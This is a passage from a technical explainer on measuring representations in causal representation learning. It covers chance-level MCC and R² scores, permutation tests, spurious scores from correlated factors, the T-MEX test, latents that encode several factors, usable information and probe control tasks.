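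Weaker encodings, such as the iVAE latents for the same data, needed more labels. On those latents, the linear version mismatched 41% of the factors with 20 labels, 20% with 100 and 2% with 1,000. Random matching would mismatch 90%. The reference matching for this dataset came from Pearson correlations on the test set, so a nonlinear method that disagreed with Pearson for a good reason would still count as wrong.

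On the rendered Causal3DIdent images with CITRIS-VAE latents and 100 labels, matching by Spearman correlation mismatched 17% of the factors, compared with 1% for the spline version of the Group Lasso. Some of these factors are angles, which may partly explain the higher error with Spearman correlation.

The strengths help choose latent-factor pairs, but they are poor evidence of how well a latent encodes a factor because they depend on the penalty and on the other latents. After matching, the reported R² should come from a single-latent probe on fresh data.

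### How high chance alone can score

Suppose none of the latents carries any information about a factor. With n samples, each latent's correlation with the factor is then approximately normal, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1/√n. For 1,000 samples the standard deviation is 0.032, and a single latent has only about a 0.16% chance of a correlation beyond ±0.1. Among 4,096 latents, six or seven will pass that mark. The largest of m such correlations is about

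√(2 ln m / n),

which is 0.13 for 4,096 latents and 1,000 samples.

A correlation of 0.13 corresponds to an R² of 0.017, but scoring a flexible probe on its training data inflates R² more than this. With 20 bins and 1,000 samples, an uninformative latent has an average training R² of 0.019, and the best of 4,096 such latents reaches about 0.05. With 100 samples, the best of them exceeds 0.4.

Scoring on held-out data prevents a curve from scoring higher by fitting noise in its training samples, but it does not remove the effect of picking the highest score. With 800 samples for fitting the 20 bins and 200 for scoring, an uninformative latent scores about −0.02 on average. The best of 4,096 such latents still scores about 0.05, because some curves match the 200 scoring samples by chance.

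Joshi and colleagues measured this effect by replacing the encoder with random numbers. They varied the number of latents m relative to the number of samples n and to the number of factors d. With as many latents as factors, MCC was about 0.3 when m/n was 0.1, about 0.5 at 0.2, 0.83 at 0.5 and about 0.95 at 1. They concluded that MCC is unreliable whenever m/n exceeds roughly 0.1.

Their own formula for the effect, the square root above, does not support a threshold on m/n. It depends on the logarithm of m, so the same ratio can mean a serious problem or almost none:

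| Latents m | Samples n | m/n | Largest chance correlation, √(2 ln m / n) | Its square |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 0.1 | 0.21 | 0.046 |
| 10 | 20 | 0.5 | 0.48 | 0.23 |
| 64 | 500 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.017 |
| 4,096 | 300 | 13.7 | 0.24 | 0.055 |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 4.1 | 0.13 | 0.017 |
| 4,096 | 8,192 | 0.5 | 0.045 | 0.002 |

Chance correlations are negligible in the last row, where the ratio is five times the supposed maximum, but reach 0.21 in the first row, where the ratio is right at that maximum.

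The 0.83 is also hard to explain. Joshi and colleagues do not say how many latents and samples produced it. The formula values they print beside their observed scores match ten latents with 100, 50, 20 and 10 samples, which would make 0.83 the result for ten latents and 20 samples. But the average MCC of pure noise at those sizes should be at most about 0.43, and even two latents and four samples would give only about 0.6. Joshi and colleagues attribute the excess partly to the heavy tails of the t-distribution, but that distribution describes a rescaled correlation. The correlation itself has lighter tails than a normal variable with the same variance. The experiment is good evidence that noise can produce a high MCC in small samples, but 0.83 should not serve as a reference value for other studies.

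In the same experiment, R² stayed near 0 at every combination of sizes. That R² uses all the latents together, without selecting the best ones. Matching on a matrix of single-latent R² values does select high-scoring latents, so the resulting score may not stay near 0.

### Separate splits and shuffled labels

The simplest remedy is to choose the latent or the matching on the tuning set and report its R² on the scoring set. With 20 bins and 1,000 fitting samples, an uninformative latent selected for a chance high score then scores about −0.02, as it would have without any search. Rotating the fitting, tuning and scoring sets and averaging the results uses the data more fully. If a different latent is selected each time, either several latents encode the factor about equally well or none encodes it clearly, and the two cases can be told apart by their scores.

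The other remedy is a permutation test, which measures how high the search scores when there is nothing to find:

1. Shuffle the factor values across samples, moving all of a sample's factors together so that the factors keep their correlations with each other.
2. Rerun the whole procedure on the shuffled data, including the tuning of the probes, the choice of latents and the matching.
3. Record the final score, such as the best R² for a factor or the mean of the diagonal.
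4. Repeat with new shuffles and compare the real score with the recorded ones.

If 39 of 999 shuffles score at least as high as the real data, the p-value is (39 + 1)/(999 + 1) = 0.04. Recording the largest entry of each shuffled matrix gives a threshold that applies to every entry of the real matrix, regardless of the number of latents and factors. For video data, both shuffles and data splits should keep each sequence intact.

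Shuffling the factor labels only after choosing the best latent makes the p-value too small. Suppose the best of 4,096 uninformative latents has a correlation of 0.12 with the factor in 1,000 samples. Shuffling the labels for that latent alone almost never gives a correlation that high, so the p-value is near 0.0001. Rerunning the search over all 4,096 latents on each shuffle routinely gives a best correlation around 0.12.

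Permutation also accounts for overlap between latents, whereas the formula assumes they are independent. Real latents often overlap, and a thousand near-copies of one latent give only about one chance of a lucky score. Shuffling the factors leaves the latents unchanged, so the null baseline reflects their actual overlap.

Joshi and colleagues recommend reporting a null baseline next to every score, computed on a random or constant encoder with the same numbers of latents, samples and factors. Random numbers work, but a constant encoder can't be used for MCC because correlation with a constant is undefined. Comparing against an untrained network tests whether training helped, but it isn't a null baseline, because the network's latents are functions of the image and usually carry some information about the factors.

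A hundred shuffles are usually enough to report the average and the 95th percentile of the null scores. If the researcher chose and scored latents on separate data, the average should be at or slightly below 0, and a clearly positive average means information from the scoring data has leaked into the earlier steps.

A latent can beat the baseline with a score too small to be of practical interest. With 4,096 latents and 10,000 samples, the largest chance correlation is about 0.04, which is an R² of about 0.0016, so even an R² of 0.01 would be far beyond chance. A permutation test also cannot show whether a latent encodes the factor itself or another factor correlated with it, since shuffling breaks both relations.

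### A check on a real optical system

*Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System* shows how these scores look when methods fail. The researchers used a light tunnel, a box with a coloured light source at one end, a camera at the other and two rotating polarising filters between them. The five factors were the brightness of the red, green and blue lights and the angles of the two filters. A network trained with the true values recovered all five from held-out images, so the images contained the necessary information.

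A contrastive method with five latents had an MCC of 0.89 on pictures from a noise-free simulator of the tunnel, but only 0.29 on real pictures. The latents were still weakly related to the factors, since 0.29 is well above chance. Even with only 1,000 samples, the largest correlation among five uninformative latents would be about 0.06.

For CITRIS, the researchers followed Lippe and colleagues' procedure and computed a full matrix, scoring every factor from each group of latents that CITRIS formed during training. The table gives averages over five training runs.

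| Data | Mean of the diagonal | Largest off-diagonal entry |
|---|---|---|
| Real pictures | 0.09 | 0.62 |
| Simulated pictures | 0.12 | 0.64 |

On average, the latents assigned to a factor explained about a tenth of its variance, but at least one group of latents explained more than 60% of the variance of a factor it was not assigned to. The factors in the 1,000 test samples were drawn independently, so correlation between factors does not explain the high entries in the matrix. Chance does not explain them either, because the matrix has only a few dozen entries.

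The diagonal here is based on the method's own assignment of these groups to factors, not on the best matching. A model that separated the factors well but assigned its latents to the wrong ones would therefore also have a low diagonal and high off-diagonal entries. Finding the best matching on the same matrix would show how much of the failure comes from wrong assignments. When the researchers fixed the assignment in advance instead of letting the method learn it, the final scores did not improve, so wrong assignments are unlikely to be the whole explanation.

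## High scores that come from correlated factors

The factors in most datasets are correlated, unlike those in the light-tunnel test. If high balls tend to be on the right of the picture, a latent that encodes only horizontal position also predicts height. This is spurious capture, a high probe score for a factor that the latent does not encode.

Fokkema and colleagues mention a model that learns to associate cows with mountains because its training photos come from Switzerland. Suppose half the photos show a cow, and mountains appear in 90% of those and 10% of the others. A latent that is 1 for mountains and 0 otherwise has a correlation of 0.8 with the presence of a cow, so it explains 64% of the variance in that factor even though it encodes only the presence of mountains.

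### How a tied factor produces a score

The same happens with continuous factors. Let z₁ and z₂ be standard Gaussians with correlation 0.8, and let the latent c equal z₂. The average of z₁ at each value of c is 0.8c, so the best R² for predicting z₁ from c is 0.8² = 0.64.

If the latent is a noisy copy of z₂, its scores for z₁ and z₂ fall together. *The Third Pillar of Causal Analysis?* (Yao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) derives the relation for the case where z₁ is a multiple of z₂ plus independent noise. The latent's R² for z₁ is then its R² for z₂ multiplied by the share of z₁'s variance that z₂ explains. That share is 0.64 here, so a latent that scores 0.9 for z₂ scores 0.9 × 0.64 = 0.58 for z₁.

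In their simulation, they generated five factors from linear equations and trained a model to produce one latent that encodes only the first. The latent's R² was 0.998 for the first factor, but also 0.75 for the second and 0.80 for the third. The equations imply exactly these last two values. The second factor works out to three times the first plus noise of variance 3, so the first explains 9/12 of its variance. The third is four times the first plus noise of variance 4, so the first explains 16/20 of its variance.

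A nonlinear probe can detect dependence between factors that a linear probe misses. Suppose z₁ = z₂² plus independent noise of variance 0.5, where z₂ is a standard Gaussian, and again c = z₂. The Pearson correlation between c and z₁ is 0, so a linear probe that predicts z₁ from c scores 0. A nonlinear probe can square c, and since z₂² has variance 2, its R² is 2/2.5 = 0.8. Joshi and colleagues use a relation of this form as an example of dependence that linear measures cannot detect.

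The probe has correctly found that c predicts z₁, and its held-out score settles at 0.8 as the sample grows. The probe is not overfitting, but it would still be wrong to conclude from this score that c encodes z₁.

You can often detect the problem by comparing the scores in the latent's row of the score matrix. In the Gaussian example, c scores 1 for z₂ and 0.64 for z₁, so z₂ is the better explanation. This check requires labels for z₂, and it can fail even with them. If z₁ is again z₂² plus noise and c = z₂², the latent depends only on z₂ but scores 0 for z₂ and 0.8 for z₁. Predicting the latent from each factor resolves this case, because z₂ determines c exactly and z₁ does not.

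Testing one factor at a time cannot reveal any of this. Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) point out in *From Isolation to Entanglement* that researchers usually evaluate each feature they extract from a neural network in isolation, and implicitly assume that the underlying concepts are independent. They propose testing several concepts together, such as a text's sentiment, domain, voice and tense.

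### How correlation raises MCC

MCC has the same weakness. Joshi and colleagues work out its value for three factors of variance 1, where z₁ is uncorrelated with the others and z₂ and z₃ have correlation ρ. One latent copies z₁, and the other two mix z₂ and z₃. In their simplest case,

MCC = (1 + 2√((1 + ρ)/2)) / 3.

This is 0.80 when ρ = 0 and 0.97 when ρ = 0.8, although the encoder is the same.

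The formula applies to an extreme encoder in which both mixed latents equal z₂ + z₃. The two latents are identical, so even together they cannot recover z₂ and z₃ separately. An invertible mix, which loses no information, has a different formula. If the latents are z₂ + εz₃ and εz₂ + z₃, with ε between 0 and 1, then

MCC = (1 + 2(1 + ερ)/√(1 + ε² + 2ερ)) / 3.

The table compares the two encoders, with ε = 0.5 for the invertible mix.

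| Correlation ρ | −0.8 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCC, two identical sums | 0.54 | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.91 | 0.97 |
| MCC, invertible mix | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.96 | 0.99 |

When ρ is close to 1, z₂ and z₃ are nearly equal, so any sum of them is almost a multiple of either one. When ρ is close to −1, z₃ is nearly −z₂, and z₂ + 0.5z₃ is nearly 0.5z₂. The MCC of the invertible mix therefore approaches 1 at both ends. By the formula, it reaches 1 only in the limit, although Yao and colleagues write that MCC would be 1 for a linear mix of this kind.

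Each MCC includes a perfect score for z₁, which the first latent copies, so correlation between factors raises the MCC less than it raises the score of a single latent. The latent z₂ + z₃ explains (1 + ρ)/2 of the variance of z₂, which is 0.5 without correlation and 0.9 when ρ = 0.8. Joshi and colleagues recommend R² over MCC when factors are correlated, but they compute R² with a probe on all latents together, so their recommendation does not apply to single-latent R².

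Their experiments used random matrices to mix Gaussian factors, with the same correlation ρ between every pair. As ρ increased, MCC rose towards the score of a perfect encoder, and the bias was sharper with more factors. A latent that averages d such factors shows why. It explains (1 + (d − 1)ρ)/d of the variance of each factor. Raising ρ from 0 to 0.8 increases this share from 0.5 to 0.9 for two factors, but from 0.10 to 0.82 for ten.

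Joshi and colleagues also varied the matrix's condition number, the ratio of its largest to its smallest stretch, as a measure of entanglement. MCC changed with the correlation but hardly at all with the condition number. This is weak evidence that MCC ignores the amount of mixing, because by their formula even a condition number of 1 gives a random rotation, which already mixes all the factors. The disentanglement part of DCI separated the perfect encoder from the mixed ones more clearly, but it fell close to zero under even moderate mixing, where it could no longer distinguish a mixed encoder from an uninformative one.

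### When one factor is a function of another

Partly correlated factors each keep some variation of their own. If z₂ = z₁³, neither factor varies independently of the other, so no amount of data can show which one a latent encodes. A latent that determines one also determines the other, so a flexible single-latent probe can reach the maximum score of 1 for both. Spearman correlation is also the same for both.

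A linear probe does give different scores for the two factors. For a Gaussian z₁, the latent c = z₁ has a linear R² of 1 for z₁ and 0.60 for z₂. But the difference shows only which scale the latent is on, and element-wise recovery does not require a particular scale.

When one factor is a function of another and the function loses information, the scores can partly determine which factor the latent encodes. Suppose z₂ is the sign of z₁. A latent equal to z₁ scores 1 for both factors, while a latent equal to the sign scores 1 for z₂ but 2/π ≈ 0.64 for a Gaussian z₁. A score near 1 for z₁ therefore shows that the latent contains more than the sign.

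In Joshi and colleagues' electrical circuit, resistance is a function of temperature, and voltage is current times resistance. The four factors have only two degrees of freedom, so an encoder that recovers temperature and current has captured the information in all four. An encoder with a latent for voltage is also valid, and which description is better depends on what the representation is for.

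Dependencies that involve several factors are harder to notice. If one factor is the product of two independent factors with mean zero, its correlation with each of them is zero, so a table of pairwise correlations would not reveal that the two together determine the third. It is therefore worth fitting a nonlinear regression of each factor on all the others before testing any latent. If the regression predicts a factor almost perfectly, researchers can drop that factor or treat the dependent factors as a group.

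A functional dependence between factors can also lower a score. If z₂ = z₁³ and the encoder is perfect, a nonlinear DCI probe can predict each of these factors from either of their two latents. It may spread importance over both latents, which lowers the disentanglement score. A linear probe avoids this because each factor is an exact linear function of one latent. Joshi and colleagues instead attribute the linear probe's success to z₁ and z₁³ being uncorrelated for a Gaussian, but their correlation is 0.77.

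### Sampling the factors independently

The most direct remedy is to test on data in which the factors are independent. The best possible R² for predicting z₁ is then 0 from a latent equal to z₂ and still 1 from a latent equal to z₁.

For CITRIS, Lippe and colleagues rendered all the images for fitting and scoring the probes from independently sampled factors, because the factors in their video data are strongly related. In their version of Pong, for example, the paddles follow the ball, so even a perfect latent for the ball's height would predict the height of the paddles. Probes larger than their two-layer networks of width 128 did not detect noticeably more correlation, which suggests that a latent's low scores for other factors were not due to a weak probe.

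The probe must be both fitted and scored on independent data. In the Gaussian example, a probe fitted on the correlated data predicts 0.8c for z₁. On independent data, its squared error averages 1 + 0.64 = 1.64, so R² is −0.64. The negative score correctly suggests that something is wrong, but we can learn little about the latent from its size, which reflects the correlation in the fitting data.

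Some researchers still test on independent factors. *Coordinated Disentanglement with Iterative Mode Discovery Under Hidden Correlations* (2026) trains models on correlated data but measures disentanglement on uncorrelated test sets. In its comparison, some methods that forced parts of the representation to be independent lost information about the factors.

If nobody can generate new inputs, a balanced subset may be enough. The 1,000 photographs contain 450 with a cow and mountains, 50 with only a cow, 50 with only mountains and 450 with neither. Keeping 50 of each kind discards 80% of the photographs, but cows and mountains are unrelated in the remaining 200, so the mountain latent scores 0 for cows.

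Weighting the samples to imitate independence keeps every sample, but a few samples with rare factor combinations can dominate the result. For two Gaussian factors, the weights have infinite variance once the correlation reaches 0.5. Neither method works if one factor is a function of the other, because the necessary combinations do not exist.

#### Inputs unlike the training data

Sampling the factors independently can produce inputs that the encoder has rarely or never seen. For standard Gaussian factors with correlation 0.8, the difference z₁ − z₂ lies within ±1.24 for 95% of the training samples. If the factors are independent, 38% of the samples fall outside that range.

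Temporal Causal3DIdent has a clearer example. The program that generates the training sequences moves the object's horizontal and vertical positions towards 1.5 times the sine and cosine of its roll angle. Most training positions therefore lie near a circle of radius 1.5. If test positions are uniform over the full range of −2 to 2, about 65% of them are more than 0.3 from that circle.

The training data include some positions off the circle, because in each frame every factor has a 10% chance of an intervention that replaces its value with a random one. CITRIS averaged an R² of 0.98 on teapot images with independent factors, so any unfamiliar combinations did little harm there. That result doesn't show that they would do little harm with a dataset that has no interventions.

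A low score on independent data can therefore mean that the latent never encoded the factor, or that the encoder fails on unfamiliar inputs. Scoring the latent for the other factors helps distinguish these cases. If c predicts z₁ only on the correlated data but predicts z₂ equally well on the correlated and independent data, the encoder is working and the latent encodes z₂. If all the scores drop on the independent data, the encoder has probably failed to generalise.

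### What a latent adds to the other factors

When data with independent factors are unavailable, researchers can check whether the latent helps predict the factor z₁ once the other factors are accounted for. They first regress z₁ on the other factors, then add the latent. The partial R² is the gain in R² divided by the share of variance the first regression left unexplained.

The table shows four latents for standard Gaussian factors with correlation 0.8. The noise in the second row has variance 0.5625, which gives the second and third rows the same ordinary R². The last column, from the reverse regression, gives the share of the latent's variance that z₁ explains beyond z₂.

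| Latent c | R² for z₁ | R² for z₁, independent factors | Partial R² for z₁, given z₂ | Share of the latent's variance added by z₁ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| z₁ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.36 |
| z₁ + noise | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.39 | 0.23 |
| z₂ | 0.64 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| z₂ + 0.1z₁ | 0.69 | 0.01 | 1 | 0.003 |

The second and third latents have the same single-latent score but different partial R² values. The partial R² is misleading for the fourth latent, because once z₂ is known, subtracting it from the latent leaves 0.1z₁, from which the probe recovers z₁ exactly. A noiseless latent with even a small trace of a factor therefore has a partial R² of 1. The last column shows how small the trace is, so it is best to report that value alongside the partial R².

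A first-step regression that is too rigid can also make the latent appear to add information when it doesn't. Suppose again that z₁ is z₂² plus noise of variance 0.5, and the latent is c = z₂². A linear regression of z₁ on z₂ scores 0, and adding the latent raises the score to 0.8. The score rises only because a linear regression on z₂ cannot fit z₂². A flexible enough regression would reach 0.8 without the latent.

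The comparison also loses power as the correlation rises. At a correlation of 0.8, 36% of the variance in z₁ remains once z₂ is known, but at 0.99 only 2% remains. For the noisy copy of z₁, the partial R² falls from 0.39 to 0.03, and detecting it takes about 18 times as many samples. If z₂ = z₁³, z₂ determines z₁ exactly, so no variance remains and the partial R² is undefined.

Correlation also makes it harder to match latents to factors. Fokkema and colleagues note that if the features of two latents are completely correlated, no amount of data is enough to identify the right match. Their guarantee for the Group Lasso covers only correlations below 1/14, so it does not apply to latents that perfectly copy two factors with correlation 0.8, although the method may still work.

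### The T-MEX test

Yao and colleagues turn the conditional comparison into a formal score called Test-based Measurement Exclusivity (T-MEX). The researcher lists which factors each latent should depend on. For every pair of latent and factor, a statistical test checks whether the two are independent given all the other factors. If the test rejects independence, the pair counts as linked. T-MEX is the number of pairs for which the test result differs from the researcher's list, so lower is better. It requires factor labels but no interventions, although Joshi and colleagues' summary table describes it as measuring responses to interventions.

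Even a perfect model will not always score 0, because each test has a false-positive rate, usually 5%. With one latent and two factors that should have no link to it, the expected score is at most 0.1 if the test never misses a real link. With ten latents and ten factors, 90 pairs should have no link, so the expected number of false positives is at most 4.5. Yao and colleagues recommend correcting for multiple tests when all of them use the same samples.

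The test was applied to the claim that the latent depends on the first factor alone. It used the simulation with linearly related factors, with 50 datasets of 4,096 samples for each of three models.

| Model | T-MEX | R², first factor | R², second factor | R², third factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.12 | 0.998 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| Barely trained | 1.18 | 0.67 | 0.83 | 0.87 |
| Fully trained, then mixed with the other two factors | 2.00 | 0.94 | 0.54 | 0.66 |

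For the fully trained model, 0.12 is about the false-alarm rate. The test found both unwanted links in every dataset for the deliberately mixed latent. R² was misleading, because the mixed latent scored lower for the second and third factors than the latent that did not contain them.

The mixed latent is the original latent plus 0.2 times the second factor minus 0.1 times the third. The published scores are consistent with an original latent of about minus the first factor, so the added terms partly cancelled the original latent. If training had produced the opposite sign, which would have encoded the factor equally well, the three scores would have been about 0.97, 0.86 and 0.84. Single-latent R² can therefore rise or fall when an unwanted factor enters the latent, depending on the latent's sign.

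T-MEX depends heavily on its independence test. Yao and colleagues cite a proof that, with continuous factors, no test can both control false alarms and detect every kind of dependence. A simple test, the generalised covariance measure, predicts the latent and the factor from the other factors and checks whether the two sets of errors are correlated. It misses the dependence of the latent c = z₁² on z₁ when z₁ is a standard Gaussian independent of the other factors, because the errors z₁² − 1 and z₁ are uncorrelated.

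They used the projected covariance measure instead. It checks whether adding one variable changes the average prediction of the other, so it can detect that z₁ predicts z₁². It still requires accurate regressions. In the simulation they used linear regressions, which suit linearly related factors but would be risky for the squared relation above.

In Joshi and colleagues' benchmark, T-MEX gave a perfect encoder the same near-ideal result at every correlation level when there were five or more factors. It returned no value with two factors or with very small samples.

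T-MEX also counts links without measuring their strength, so the latent z₂ + 0.1z₁ fails the test just as an equal mix of the two factors does. Reporting the share of the latent's variance that each factor adds distinguishes the two cases.

Yao and colleagues also tested whether the score matters in practice, using videos of ants from a randomised experiment. They estimated how exposure to a chemical changes grooming, using a classifier's output in place of human labels. The output should depend on the exposure only through the ants' true behaviour. Of 2,400 classifiers, they considered those more than 80% accurate. The ones that passed the conditional test gave less biased estimates of the effect on average (p = 0.0047). That p-value probably overstates the evidence, because the classifiers came from 240 settings with ten random seeds each and were all evaluated on the same videos.

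Conditional tests can correct only for factors that someone has labelled. If the Swiss photographs have labels for cows but not for mountains, the mountain latent passes every conditional test for encoding cows. New photographs of cows on flat land would show that it doesn't encode them.

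## Latents that carry more than one factor

A latent can score highly for a factor while also encoding another one. The high score shows that a probe can predict the factor from the latent, but it does not rule out other factors, even when the factors are independent. This problem is separate from correlation between factors, which can give a latent a high score for a factor it does not encode.

The simplest case is a weighted sum. Let c = z₁ + a·z₂, where z₁ and z₂ are independent standard Gaussians. The latent's variance is 1 + a², and its covariances with the two factors are 1 and a. For Gaussian variables the best predictor is a straight line, so the highest possible R² is

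1/(1 + a²) for z₁ and a²/(1 + a²) for z₂.

At a = 0.5, the two scores are 0.8 and 0.2. A latent equal to z₁ plus noise with standard deviation 0.5 would also score 0.8 for z₁, so we can't tell from this score alone whether the missing 0.2 is noise or a second factor. At a = 0.1, the scores are 0.99 and 0.01. With 1,000 scoring samples, the standard error of the lower score is about 0.006, so it is hard to distinguish from zero.

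The two scores add up to 1 in this example. More generally, if the factors are uncorrelated, one latent's linear R² values across all of them add up to at most 1. A latent with a linear R² of 0.9 for height can therefore have at most 0.1 for the other factors combined. With nonlinear probes, the R² values can add up to more than 1, even when the factors are uncorrelated.

### Two factors in one number

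Let z₁ and z₂ be independent and uniform between 0 and 1, and let

c = (⌊10z₁⌋ + z₂)/10,

where ⌊x⌋ is x rounded down to a whole number. If z₁ = 0.37 and z₂ = 0.62, then c = 0.362. The first decimal digit comes from z₁ and the remaining digits come from z₂.

A probe can recover z₂ exactly as 10c − ⌊10c⌋, so the best R² for z₂ is 1. For z₁, it can determine only an interval, such as 0.3 to 0.4, and the best guess is the midpoint, 0.35. An interval one tenth as wide as the full range has one hundredth of the variance, so the best R² for z₁ is 0.99. The latent's correlation is 0.99 with z₁ and 0.1 with z₂, so the linear R² values are 0.98 and 0.01. Someone who used only a linear probe would conclude that c is an almost perfect copy of z₁ and contains almost no information about z₂.

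z₂ is a sawtooth with ten teeth when plotted against c. A regression tree needs several leaves per tooth to follow it. With L equal leaves on each tooth, its R² is 1 − 1/L².

| Probe | R² for z₁ | R² for z₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 0.98 | 0.01 |
| Tree, 2 equal leaves | 0.75 | 0 |
| Tree, 10 equal leaves (1 per tooth) | 0.99 | 0 |
| Tree, 20 equal leaves (2 per tooth) | 0.99 | 0.75 |
| Tree, 100 equal leaves (10 per tooth) | 0.99 | 0.99 |
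| Any function | 0.99 | 1 |

Standard tree-fitting methods may not find these leaves because they choose one split at a time. The best first split explains only about 5% of the variance in z₂. A method that stops when a split gains too little may make no splits at all, and z₂ would then score 0.

Some ordinary quantities have the same structure as this artificial-looking construction. Lippe and colleagues made videos of a ball in one of two boxes. The ball's horizontal position depends on which box it is in and where it is inside that box. If the boxes sit side by side and fill the picture, a latent equal to the horizontal position determines both factors, with a linear R² of 0.75 for the box and 0.25 for the position inside it. An intervention in the videos moved the ball to the other box without changing its position inside the box, and CITRIS learned to store the two factors in separate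 latents. Whether a latent carries one factor or two therefore depends partly on how the researcher lists the factors.

### Does the latent encode the second factor?

If a probe predicts z₂ perfectly from a latent on new data, the latent must contain information about z₂, because a probe cannot add information that its input lacks.

The objection is that this standard is too generous. An encrypted message contains all the information in the original text, but nobody without the key can use it. The second factor in c is also fragile. If the latent is perturbed by Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, the width of one tooth, a straight line still explains 88% of the variance in z₁, but hardly any information about z₂ survives. Such noise is common in training. Lippe and colleagues, for example, added noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 to their autoencoder's latents. Storing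 a factor in digits finer than the noise would do little to reduce the training loss of such a network.

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, turn the objection into a definition. They choose a family V of allowed predictors and measure how well the best of them predicts z with and without the latent. The measure of error is surprise, the negative logarithm of the probability that the predictor gave to the true value. The usable information, or V-information, is

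I_V(c → z) = H_V(z) − H_V(z|c),

where H_V(z) is the lowest average surprise without the latent and H_V(z|c) is the lowest with it. If V contains every possible predictor, this is ordinary mutual information. If each predictor outputs a Gaussian with variance 1/2 centred on a linear function of c, the surprise is the squared error plus a constant, and the usable information equals the linear R² multiplied by the variance of z. The same algebra works for bins, trees or splines. For the interleaved latent, the usable information about z₂, as a share of its variance, is 0.01 for straight lines, 0.75 for 20 equal leaves and 1 for all functions.

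Transforming the latent can increase usable information but not mutual information. Replacing c with 10c − ⌊10c⌋ raises the linear R² for z₂ from 0.01 to 1. *Data Checklist* (2024) explains that the transformation creates no new information but makes existing information easier to use. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) calls usable information observer-relative. The measure has a precise value for each family of probes but gives no basis for choosing a family.

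Xu and colleagues also prove that estimates from finite samples are reliable if the family is simple enough, although the guarantee is loose. For a linear probe with one latent and one factor, both between −1 and 1, their bound with 10,000 samples allows an error of about 0.32 at 90% confidence, while the usable information itself cannot exceed 0.5. Scoring the probe on held-out data gives a much tighter estimate.

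The choice of probe family should depend on the claim being tested. A claim that a latent encodes a factor should be tested with a simple probe, because a factor that only a jagged function can recover is of little use to anyone reading the latent. The probe should be as flexible as the data allow when the claim is that a latent is free of a factor, since any readable trace is evidence against that claim. By these standards, c encodes z₁ and does not usefully encode z₂, but it is not free of z₂.

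### Control tasks and memorisation

Hewitt and Liang (2019) raised a similar question about flexible probes for language models in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They asked whether a probe that predicts a word's part of speech finds grammar in the model's representation or learns it from the training labels. They studied ELMo, a language model that represents each word in a sentence as a long list of numbers.

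For comparison, they built a control task. They gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag from the same 45 parts of speech and kept that tag wherever the word appeared. A probe can succeed on this task only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. Selectivity is accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

| Probe | Part of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
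| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large network gained 0.1 points on the real task and 21.6 on the control. Shrinking the hidden layer or penalising large weights improved selectivity with little loss of accuracy. Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training and was the most popular way to restrain probes, did not reliably improve selectivity. Even after Hewitt and Liang tuned neural networks for selectivity, the networks were more accurate than a simpler probe on the harder task of finding which word each word depends on, so some of the information about sentence structure was probably nonlinear.

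#### How much a probe on one latent can memorise

To adapt the control task, a researcher needs groups of inputs that occur in both the fitting and the scoring data, such as several pictures of each scene. Each group gets a random target value. Suppose there are V equally common groups, each with its own value of the latent, and plenty of pictures of each. A probe with p adjustable terms besides the constant then has an expected R² of about

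p/(V − 1).

With 1,000 scenes, this is 0.001 for a straight line, 0.003 for a cubic and 0.019 for 20 bins. A linear probe on 500 latents that vary independently across the scenes would reach 0.50. Restricting the probe to one latent therefore prevents most memorisation, as long as the curve is simple.

A single number has room to encode several factors. The robot-arm images in MPI3D have seven factors with 1,036,800 possible combinations, and 20 bits are enough to give each combination its own code. A 32-bit latent could therefore in principle identify every picture. A probe with one bin per combination could then learn any target, given enough pictures of each combination.

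Low selectivity is hard to interpret because a flexible probe can have none even when the encoding is perfect and linear. Suppose a factor has ten equally common, evenly spaced levels and the latent copies it exactly. On a control task that assigns each level a random value, a linear probe scores 0.11 on average, a cubic probe 0.33 and a ten-bin probe 1. All three score 1 on the real factor, so their selectivities are 0.89, 0.67 and 0.

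*Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a probe for language models that scored 74.48% on a control task for parts of speech, only 19.80 points below its score on the real task. By this measure it was the least selective probe in the comparison, but other experiments in the paper indicated the opposite. The control task gives each word a random tag, on the assumption that the representation then can't contain the answer. The paper questions this assumption, because a representation that identifies the word contains everything needed to look up its tag. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) takes high selectivity as a sign that the representation encodes the property, but treats low selectivity as inconclusive.

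A control task for the interleaved latent divides z₁ and z₂ into tenths and gives each of the 100 combinations its own random value. The control R² is about 0.01 for a line, 0.19 for a tree with 20 equal leaves, and 1 for a tree with 100. The 20-leaf tree scores 0.75 for z₂, far above its control, so it has found a regular pattern. The 100-leaf tree could have fitted any pattern equally well. Selectivity measures how much freedom the probe had, but it does not settle whether a sawtooth counts as an encoding.

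#### Controls for other questions

*Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021) shuffles the targets sample by sample, ten times for its regression tasks. It reports the probe error reduction, which is 1 minus the ratio of the real error to the average error on shuffled targets. A shuffled target does not recur within a scene, so the probe cannot gain by memorising it, and the measure corrects for noise in the fitted curve rather than for memorisation. For a 20-bin probe fitted on 200 samples, with a latent that explains half of the factor's variance, the held-out squared error is about 0.55 times the factor's variance and the shuffled error is about 1.10 times. The error reduction is then 0.50, which is the true share, while the held-out R² is 0.45.

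Another control shuffles one factor while holding a second fixed. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict whether patching in an internal state from a language model's reasoning would succeed. Patches from earlier positions succeeded more often, so a probe could score well just by recognising the position. One control gave each position a single random label, and another shuffled the real labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes did better on the real labels than on the labels shuffled within positions. The equivalent for a latent in a ball dataset is to shuffle the heights among pictures with nearly the same horizontal position. If the score barely drops, the probe was relying on horizontal position.

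### Loss-capacity curves and explicitness

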